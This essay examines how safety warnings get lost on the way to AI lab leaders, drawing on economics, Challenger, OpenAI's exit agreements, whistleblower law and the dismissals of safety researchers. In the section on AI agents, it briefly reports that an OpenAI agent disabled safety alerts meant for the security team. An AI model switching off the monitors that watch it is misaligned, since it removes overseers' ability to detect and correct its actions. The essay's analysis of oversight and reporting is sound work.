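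Leaders may not solve the problem by gathering some evidence of their own. That evidence is useful in itself, but *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) showed that it can also make the adviser's message less informative.

Leaders at a lab can ask for the logs or have another team repeat the test, so the assumption that nobody can check the message is too pessimistic. A manager who reports to the same people every week also has a reputation to protect. How much checking helps depends on how often leaders do it, and they rely on managers because they have little time themselves.

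### Yes men

People may also soften a report when they have no stake in the decision. The economist Canice Prendergast described how this happens in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). A boss who cannot measure a subordinate's work directly may judge it by how closely the findings match the boss's own impression. A subordinate who has some idea of that impression can then make the work look better by moving the findings closer to it.

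Suppose an analyst's tests point to a 30% chance that a safeguard will fail, and she knows that her boss expects 10%. She reports 20%. Her boss takes this as independent evidence, although she lowered it towards the boss's own guess. Stronger rewards for good work make the problem worse, so Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better with weaker ones, accepting less effort in return for more honest reports. A remedy with fewer drawbacks is for leaders to keep their own guess to themselves, when they can, until they have read the results.

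### Reluctance to give bad news

Fear of reprisal keeps some people quiet, but people hold back bad news even from strangers who have no power over them. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser demonstrated this in a 1970 laboratory experiment, which *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes in detail. While a volunteer worked on a task, an experimenter came in and announced that an absent participant should call home for good news or, in other sessions, bad news. The experimenters left, and an actor playing the absent participant walked in.

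Almost all the volunteers (35 out of 36) mentioned that there was a message, but most of those with bad news didn't say it was bad. Only 26% did, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call. When the news was good, 82% said so.

In a 1972 follow-up, each volunteer met either the person the news was about or a third party. Everyone passed good news on to the person concerned, but only half passed on bad news. Of the volunteers who met a third party, 85% said whether the news was good or bad. A test result that threatens a launch is bad news for the head of the product team in particular. If the finding carries over to AI labs, the engineer who found the problem will describe it more openly to colleagues on other projects than to the product head, who most needs to know.

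In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) studied why people hesitate to share bad news by asking students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam result and that the friend then asked about it. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average reluctance to tell was 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Reluctance was associated mainly with fear of upsetting the friend, and only weakly with fear of blame. A lab that promises not to punish messengers could therefore still miss some bad news because people don't want to upset the recipient. However, a student imagining a talk with a close friend is in a considerably different position from an engineer briefing a vice-president.

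People may remain reluctant to pass on bad news even when the stakes are high. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports a field experiment in which experimenters "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. The messages were good or bad for the addressee, and either important or trivial. Fewer postcards with bad news came back than those with good news, but only when the message was important. This pattern appeared in every city except Madrid.

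People may behave differently when passing on news is their job. Head and colleagues asked 35 students to play a middle manager and explicitly instructed them to tell the managers below them whether their budget requests had succeeded. The students chose to deliver bad news face to face more often than by memo or telephone, although the researchers had expected them to avoid this by sending memos. The sample was small, and the students were passing news down the hierarchy, which is presumably easier than telling a superior. Still, a clear duty to report rules out withholding the content of the news, as most of Rosen and Tesser's volunteers did.

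### NASA's odds of losing a shuttle

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, by the physicist Richard Feynman, gives the best-known example of leaders and engineers judging the same risk differently. Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA eventually lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

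It is tempting to see this as a warning that shrank a thousandfold on the way up, perhaps by a factor of ten at each of three layers. Feynman's details do not fit that account very well. For the main engines alone, he collected four estimates of the chance of failure:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
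| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The engineers' estimates differed by a factor of more than 30, and the manufacturer's engineers were more optimistic. NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The managers do not seem to have simply lowered anyone's estimate of the risk. Feynman thought they had either exaggerated to keep their funding or honestly believed their figure, in which case they could hardly have been talking to their engineers.

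The layered models therefore explain only part of the gap. With a better channel, the managers would have seen the figure of 1 in 100, but to close the gap they would also have had to accept it as a better estimate than their own.

Feynman found that information can also disappear when a definition changes. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked turbine blade as an engine failure. People at NASA had come to argue that only a completely broken blade should count, since cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time. Two of the longest-running test turbines had 17 cracked blades between them, yet by the new definition no engine had ever failed. A manager who read only the number of failures would have seen zero and had no reason to ask about cracks.

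### Evaluation summaries, dashboards and system cards

AI labs run the same risk when they summarise test results. In an invented example, a tester checks whether a model can break into a computer network. The result becomes shorter at each step:

1. The tester's notes record that the model succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts and ran out of time in two more when it had almost succeeded.
2. The team's summary gives a success rate of 6%, below the threshold of 8%.
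3. The report to senior staff gives the result as "threshold not reached".
4. The leaders' dashboard shows a green box.

Nobody has written anything false. But with a longer time limit the model might have succeeded in 5 of 50 attempts, or 10%, which is above the threshold. The leaders cannot see this without sending a question back down the chain. Econlib's *bureaucratic information gathering* makes a similar point about marketing departments, where misunderstandings take more effort to clear up because the decision-maker does not talk directly to the experts.

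Thresholds also prevent some softening. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend that labs use key risk indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for a risk, such as a model's score on certain tasks. The lab decides in advance which score requires which safeguards, so a manager has less room to describe a bad score as "somewhat elevated". But an indicator covers only what somebody thought to measure, so they also want testers to search for dangers that nobody has listed. Some of these testers would be outsiders, who are a duplicate channel in Downs's terms, and labs would promise not to suppress what the outsiders find.

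Leaders could get more from a dashboard if it showed how close each score was to its threshold and linked to the tester's own notes. The order of a written summary may matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *GM and the Science of Burying Bad News* describes experiments in which a slight majority of people giving mixed news preferred to start with the good part, while more than three-quarters of those receiving it wanted the bad part first. An executive who stops reading halfway would be better off with the bad news first.

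System cards are summaries that labs write for outsiders, and labs want their models to look safe. Under Crawford and Sobel's theory of strategic communication, this would make reassuring phrases such as "low risk" the least informative part. Specific numbers are more useful because outside testers with access to the model can try to reproduce them.

Shorter reporting chains and better summaries do not help if leaders hear a warning and decide not to act on it. Jon Christian, in *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter's Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*, relays a Wall Street Journal report of such a case. Before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the future attacker's conversations, and employees urged the company's leaders to alert the police. The leaders chose not to. By this account, the warning reached the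 leaders, so any failure was in their decision.

### AI agents as links in the chain

AI agents now relay reports too, and they can fail to pass them on. In October 2026, an OpenAI agent switched off safety alerts meant for the company's security team, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

Agents also weaken the original reason for filtering, since a lab can have them read all 1,000 reports at little cost. Three agents could work as a committee without taking up managers' time. But copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If all three miss the same two real warnings and pass on the same 99 false alarms, the leaders get the same reports a single agent would have sent. To gain from a second reader, the lab needs one that makes different mistakes, such as a person or a differently trained model.

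## Why staff stay silent, and what happens when they speak

Even a lab that reads every report can act only on concerns that someone raises. Whether an employee raises a concern depends on how likely leaders are to act on it, how speaking up could harm the employee, and what happens if the concern turns out to be wrong.

### The choice facing an employee

Suppose a researcher thinks that her worry has a probability *p* of being justified and that, if it is, speaking up has a probability *q* of preventing the harm. Preventing it is worth *V* to her. Speaking costs her *c* in time and goodwill, and a further *w* if she is wrong. She gains by speaking if

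*pqV* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*w*

If *p* is 0.3, *V* is 100, *c* is 4 and *w* is 10, the right-hand side is 4 + 7 = 11. She therefore speaks only if she thinks her chance of being heard is above 11/30, or about 37%. If the lab stops penalising false alarms, *w* falls to zero and the threshold falls to 4/30, or about 13%.

Early evidence is usually much weaker than this. The three teams in the earlier worked example each had a 4% case. At that probability, the researcher gains at most 4 by speaking and loses 13.6, so she would keep quiet even if leaders always listened. A lab that wants to hear about weak evidence has to make sure that reporting it does almost no harm to the person who reports it.

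A safety concern can be more likely to go unreported when more people share it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma, in which one report is enough to benefit everyone but the person who makes it bears a personal loss. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, speaking and waiting are equally good for each person, so the chance that all the others stay silent must equal the loss from speaking divided by the benefit. If the loss is a fifth of the benefit, the chance that nobody speaks is 4% with two people and 17% with ten. The model leaves out that real colleagues can agree on who will speak.

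### Exit, voice and loyalty

Staff can also leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, which means leaving an organisation in decline, from voice, which means trying to change it. Loyalty delays exit and gives voice more time to work. A complaint carries more weight if the person might leave, but the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organisation then loses its best critics.

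Hirschman noticed that people who leave an organisation can still be affected by the harm it does. A researcher who thinks a lab's models endanger the public would still expect to face that danger after resigning. This gives the researcher a reason to stay and argue, but they may stay too long in the hope of preventing something worse. Hirschman's example was the officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign in protest.

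By May 2024, eight people known for their concerns about AI safety had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. One was Jan Leike, who had co-led its team on long-term risks. He said he had disagreed with leadership about priorities "for quite some time" before reaching a breaking point. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that staff objections work partly because labs fear losing people they need. If so, a sought-after researcher has more influence than an easily replaced contractor, even if the contractor has seen something worse.

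### How silence spreads

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken offered a theory of why whole workforces stay silent about problems. They argued that employees come to share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and not worth the effort. Managers encourage these beliefs when they fear criticism, assume that they know best and treat disagreement as disloyalty. Employees also tell each other about their experiences, so one person's bad experience can silence colleagues who have never tried to speak up.

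The paper was theoretical. In a 2003 follow-up, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% said they had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. The sample was small and covered ordinary firms.

Careful record-keeping can add to the problem. Li and Zhao (2026) point out in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* that people may become less candid about failures if a lasting record links those failures to them. An AI lab that logs every mistake under the name of the person who made it may therefore learn about fewer mistakes.

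### Edmondson's hospital study

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that nobody will punish or humiliate a member for speaking up. The management scholar Amy Edmondson began studying it after a surprising result, which she published in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She had expected better hospital teams to make fewer medication errors.

Her study covered eight units in two teaching hospitals. Nurses filled in a questionnaire about their unit's leadership and teamwork. Over six months, medical researchers separately counted errors from what staff told them and from patients' charts. The counts ranged from about 2 to 24 errors per 1,000 patient-days, and the units with better-rated leaders had more recorded errors.

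Edmondson suspected that these units were more willing to talk about errors. A research assistant who knew neither the error counts nor the questionnaire results observed the units and interviewed their staff. He found that the units differed greatly in how openly staff discussed mistakes, and that the more open units tended to have higher error counts.

The study covered only eight units, and nobody could measure how many errors had occurred. Well-led units might, for example, have treated sicker patients, who need more drugs. But the study is a good reason not to read a low error count as a sign of safety.

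The same applies to AI labs. If one lab has 20 incidents and its staff report 90% of them, it records 18. If another has 60 and its staff report 10%, it records 6 and looks three times as safe. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's models had the largest known number of troubling incidents. That number depends partly on how hard people have looked, since OpenAI's retrospective review found cases that nobody had detected before. The count alone therefore can't show whether OpenAI is more or less safe than its rivals.

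A lab can estimate how many incidents it is missing if it has two independent sources. Suppose staff report 30 incidents, an audit of the logs finds 40, and 10 appear on both lists. Staff reported a quarter of the incidents the audit found. If they reported a quarter of all incidents, the true total is about 120, although the two lists together contain only 60. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. The estimate is too low if some incidents are so obvious that both sources find them.

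### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. The clause lasted for life, and even admitting it existed was a breach, according to a passage from Vox's first report that Willison (2024) reproduced. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

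Vox published a second report based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases, OpenAI had given people seven days to sign. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, the company told him he could not take part in future share sales. Shares in a private company are hard to sell any other way, so this could have made his equity nearly worthless for years.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. But Vox found Kwon's signature on a letter that explicitly stated the threat, and Altman's signature on incorporation documents from April 2023 that gave the company broad powers over former employees' equity. The signatures do not prove that Altman knew, because executives sometimes sign papers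 they have not read closely.

OpenAI backed down within a week of the first report. In a memo that CNBC saw, it told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. It also removed the clause from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it, except where it bound both sides. Vox did not name most of its sources, but the documents and OpenAI's apology confirm the main facts.

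The threat could work without being carried out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That is a very large *c* in the model above. The secrecy also meant that colleagues and outsiders could not tell whether people who left quietly were satisfied or had signed.

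In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. Their letter argued that the company's practices discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. A senator's office shared the letter with the Associated Press, which covered it in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

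Similar clauses survived elsewhere. In October 2026, a researcher who had left Google DeepMind published a lifetime non-disparagement clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Google then told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who leave and had already dropped the lifetime element for new hires. Google left existing contracts unchanged. British law already voids any term that stops a worker from making a legally protected disclosure. One employee doubted that the clause was enforceable but thought it would still intimidate people.

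### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew its exit terms, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked labs to accept four principles:

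1. Labs would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people had earned.
2. Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, through a process whose anonymity they could verify.
3. Labs would support a culture of open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
4. Labs would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

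The fourth principle is the most demanding, but the signatories accepted that once a lab had an adequate process for reporting concerns anonymously, staff should use it first.

Eleven of the 13 signatories had worked at OpenAI, and all four who still worked there signed anonymously. OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial". The Decoder noted that the company had set up an anonymous integrity hotline. The signatories had asked for more than a company-run hotline, because they wanted a route that did not depend on the company's goodwill.

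### The e-mails to executives

Before the break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees sent e-mails warning of poor monitoring. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could ship on time, The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026.

The Times saw the messages, so the account of this exchange does not depend only on memory. The claim that no new security measures followed comes from unnamed workers who were not authorised to speak. Two employees also told the paper that staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly.

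Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company took any security concern seriously, had internal channels for reporting safety issues, and recognised "a need to move faster". He added that it had slowed some AI development. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Executives had read the employees' warning and replied to it, although the article described the employees as ignored. The warning failed at the fifth of the six steps, the decision. That decision is hard to judge without knowing how specific the e-mails were, since "our monitoring is inadequate" is harder to act on than a log of an agent doing something forbidden. Whether or not the decision was right, colleagues who heard about the reply had reason to think raising such concerns was not worth the effort.

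Security warnings had met a similar response, according to the Reuters investigation that NDTV republished. Staff had raised concerns with top leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. This account also relies on unnamed sources. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security, and one of the sources said that an executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

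Outsiders also had trouble being heard. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher, told the Times that his team's report of a serious ChatGPT flaw stalled in OpenAI's official programme for reporting flaws. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and its head of information security, who were responsive. An employee without such contacts may reasonably expect less from official channels.

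### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. All three had argued for keeping models monitorable, which means building them so that people can still read the reasoning a model writes as it works.

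The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with its investigation. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

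The researchers say that OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. They described what it told them in interviews and in posts that Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported:

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
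|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
| Wang | Opening an executive's e-mail | She had asked IT to remove her access, and reported the mistake within minutes |

Korbak believes the real reason was that he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor models. In their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the leak and said the article had damaged their efforts to get labs to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies leaking to The Information.

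OpenAI says it did not dismiss the three researchers for raising safety concerns. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach went beyond what their letter described. A spokesperson told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She added that the company did not object to Wang's access to the e-mail account in itself.

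An outsider cannot tell who is right. Most of this account comes from named people, but both sides have a stake in it, and OpenAI has not said what information the three allegedly mishandled. Korbak and colleagues have not seen the charge, so they cannot answer it, but if OpenAI did find a real leak, it might have good reasons not to describe it in public.

The effect on other staff depends less on who is right. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. His account is second-hand, and OpenAI's leaders say critical debates happen there every day. Still, a cautious employee who cannot tell which rule the three broke will avoid anything similar, including conduct the company permits. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing its rules for contact with outside safety groups, as requested in the letter, without discussing the three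 cases.

Speaking as part of a large group is safer, because dismissing everyone would cripple the company. The letter mentions a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees on slowing the pace of AI development. A petition suits a general demand, but the person who finds an odd line in a log is usually alone or nearly alone.

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they also complained that the company's earlier reply, dated 31 August, had not mentioned the two employees' warnings. They gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer.

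### Internal channels and their limits

An anonymous channel makes it less risky for staff to report a concern, including one that turns out to be wrong. It works best when many people could have written the report. If only four people saw a training log, a manager can guess who wrote about it, and the details that make a report convincing also make its author easier to identify. Anonymity does little to make leaders act, and it may make a report easier to dismiss, since nobody can ask the author questions unless the channel allows replies.

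After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then reinstated him, the company commissioned an investigation. Staff had no confidential way to give the investigators information, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites.

Policies against retaliation are hard to enforce because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An employer might give this kind of explanation whether or not it was retaliating, so colleagues may suspect retaliation even when the explanation is true.

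In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised to protect them from retaliation and to send reports about that officer's conduct to the board. The company said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

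This gives an employee a clear standard to point to, which a general invitation to "raise concerns" does not. But it covers only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thought Anthropic had weakened its policy too much in February 2026 would have had no breach to report. The officer also had a say in releases at the time, so a report might challenge the judgement of the person reading it.

### What the law covers

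Traditional whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries lab staff is legal. No general law forbids a lab from training a model it cannot fully monitor, or from shortening its tests to meet a launch date. The signatories of the right-to-warn letter made this gap their main objection to existing protections.

Newer laws partly address it. The table compares California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, with European law and a bill before the US Congress.

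| | Who it protects | Concerns covered | Where staff can report them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as extended by the AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act and of many other EU laws | The employer or public authorities, and the public in limited cases |
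| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, and failure to respond properly to a danger to the public | Federal authorities, Congress or the employer |

SB 53 can cover a danger even if nobody has broken the law, but the danger must involve a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring might have struggled to show reasonable cause to believe in a danger of that size, and somebody with a 4% case would find it even harder.

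The other half of SB 53 may prove more useful. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer that breaks its own framework also violates the act, and staff whose jobs qualify can report it. A precise framework therefore exposes a lab to more reports than a vague one, since an employee would have trouble showing that a company had bypassed something as loosely defined as "the appropriate governance function".

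The act also addresses both beliefs that Morrison and Milliken described, that speaking up is futile and that it is dangerous. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible for these protections. An engineer who maintains servers could be the first to see agents misbehaving and still not be covered.

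European law covers more people and generally requires the recipient of a report to give feedback within three months. Staff may go public if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has acted in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger. The law's main weakness for raising safety concerns is that it protects reports of lawbreaking, so it may not cover reports about reckless but lawful decisions. It also offers little protection to researchers in San Francisco.

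The American bill would come closest to covering such a decision, because it applies to a company's failure to respond to a danger. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

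It is unclear whether any of this would have helped the three OpenAI researchers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that California law protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He added that disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not have legal protection (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He took no position on whether the dismissals were right.

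### When the warning is itself a secret

There is a good argument for Bullock's view. If employees could lawfully give any outside group whatever they considered relevant to safety, a lab could not keep its designs from rivals or foreign governments. Wider access to those designs might increase the danger by helping a less careful developer catch up.

The right-to-warn signatories accepted much of this and made an exception for trade secrets. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signatories, distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions or details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. A statement that executives refused to improve monitoring falls into the second group. Labs that treat all confidential information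 as trade secrets also protect themselves from embarrassment.

When a warning does contain secrets, who receives it matters more than what it contains. A regulator or a board member can hear the details without publishing them. Under the EU directive, disclosing a trade secret is lawful when it is necessary to reveal a breach and meets the directive's other conditions. American law gives immunity to people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Warnings about dangers that break no law are therefore again the difficult case.

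Outside assessors who work inside a lab could also receive such warnings, but the terms of their access to staff can limit what they publish. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that, under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

The monitoring dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to separate a warning from a secret. Balesni and his colleagues worried about new model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning, and those designs are among a lab's most valuable secrets. Balesni says he removed the secrets from his proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt, which was possible because the proposal concerned what labs in general should avoid. Removing secrets is harder when the warning is about one model. When Anthropic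 agreed to give METR's staff almost the same access as an employee, it told its own staff to share information with them, but not about model architectures. An Anthropic researcher with the same worry could tell METR that a new model had become harder to monitor, but perhaps could not explain why.

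## How warnings are weighed against a deadline

Once a warning reaches someone who can stop the work, that person has to weigh the danger against the consequences of a delay. They can misjudge this even when the warning arrives complete and everyone understands it.

### When stopping is worth it

Suppose going ahead has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*, and stopping costs *C* and prevents the harm. Going ahead then costs *pH* on average, so it is better to stop if

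*p* > *C*/*H*

If a delay costs $2 million and the harm would cost $1 billion, the delay is worthwhile when the risk of harm is above 0.2%. When a lab stops at a risk of exactly 0.2%, on average 499 of every 500 stops will turn out to have been unnecessary, and staff who remember those stops may conclude that the lab is too cautious.

A company may not bear all the harm it causes. If lawsuits and lost business amount to a tenth of the harm, and leaders count only that tenth, their threshold rises to 2%. At a 1% risk, going ahead costs everyone together $10 million on average, five times as much as the delay, but it costs the company only $1 million, half as much as the delay. Leaders who look only at the company's losses will therefore go ahead.

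A deadline raises *C*. Postponing a launch that nobody has announced might cost $200,000, which gives a threshold of 0.02%. In the week of the launch, the same postponement might cost $2 million, which raises the threshold to 0.2%. A risk of 0.1% would therefore justify postponing before the announcement but not in launch week, which is a good reason to report concerns early. Money the lab has already spent should not count, because stopping does not bring it back.

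Besides going ahead or cancelling, leaders can often wait briefly and find out more, which can be worthwhile even when the risk is too small to justify cancelling. Suppose the risk is 0.1% and a $300,000 test would settle whether the model is dangerous. Going ahead without the test costs $1 million on average, and cancelling costs $2 million. Running the test, and cancelling only if it finds the danger, costs about $302,000 on average.

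The rule also works when nobody knows the risk precisely. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is negligible and a 10% chance that it is 5%, the figure to use is the average, 0.5%, which is above the first threshold. Inconclusive evidence can therefore be a good reason to stop.

### The Challenger launch decision

NASA's decision to launch the shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 is probably the best-documented case of managers setting aside a warning the night before a deadline. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA had come to see the damaged O-rings as an acceptable risk because the engineers' fixes seemed to work and the shuttle kept returning safely. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept anomalies as normal because earlier ones did no harm.

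The shuttle's safe returns were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as NASA's working engineers thought, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% (0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79). If the risk was 1 in 100,000, as management thought, the chance was almost 100%. Someone who at first thought the two figures equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after 24 safe flights. Damage to the seals was itself evidence of danger, even when the shuttle landed safely.

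On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a teleconference with officials at NASA's Marshall centre. The forecast was much colder than for any previous launch, and the engineers feared the cold would stop the O-rings from sealing. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

NASA questioned the recommendation and asked for a reassessment and more data. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, told the Presidential Commission that his colleagues asked for about five minutes to confer and took about half an hour. They then said that the evidence on temperature was "inconclusive" and that they therefore recommended a launch. According to the Online Ethics Center, Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, had at first advised against flying but changed his recommendation under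 pressure from NASA and his own management.

"Inconclusive, therefore launch" makes sense only if launching is the default unless someone proves it unsafe. Thiokol later explained that its engineers could not prove that launching was unsafe. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, complained to the commission that this reversed the usual burden of proof, since contractors normally had to show that their hardware was ready to fly. The stopping rule did not require anyone to prove that the O-rings would fail. With seven lives and a shuttle at stake, even a 1% risk would almost certainly have justified waiting for a warmer day.

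The evidence was also stronger than it looked. The discussion focused on flights with damaged O-rings, and these had occurred in both cool and warm weather. When the commission looked at every flight, it found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below and on only 3 of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the case because the commission chose its temperature cutoff after seeing the data. Still, everyone on the call could have had the same flight data.

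The senior officials who gave final approval heard none of this discussion. The Presidential Commission found that they did not know about Thiokol's initial recommendation, the recent O-ring problems or the engineers' continuing opposition. The Commission considered it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The managers on the teleconference had heard the full warning, and could have stopped the launch by passing it on to these officials.

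### Vaughan's reading and its critics

Vaughan concluded that the disaster resulted from "mistake, not misconduct", rejecting the commission's view that managers knowingly took a chance. In her account, NASA had accepted O-ring damage through a series of small decisions that each followed its procedures. By January 1986, the managers believed they were applying normal standards, and the engineers were asking for a new temperature limit without the kind of data NASA usually required.

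The main criticism of this account is that it leaves too little room for individual responsibility. If the launch was routine in a culture that had already accepted the risk, the disaster looks inevitable. The events of that evening suggest that it could have been prevented. The engineers had discussed problems with the joints in cold weather for years, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, and they explicitly warned that the cold could cause a disaster. Thiokol's managers opposed the launch at the start of the evening and supported it at the end. The culture was the same throughout, so it cannot fully explain why they changed their minds.

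Vaughan's account is still useful because it explains why a decent manager might find the second recommendation reasonable. It also suggests that replacing the managers would not be enough, since their successors would inherit the same standards for what counts as an acceptable flight.

### Normalisation in AI labs

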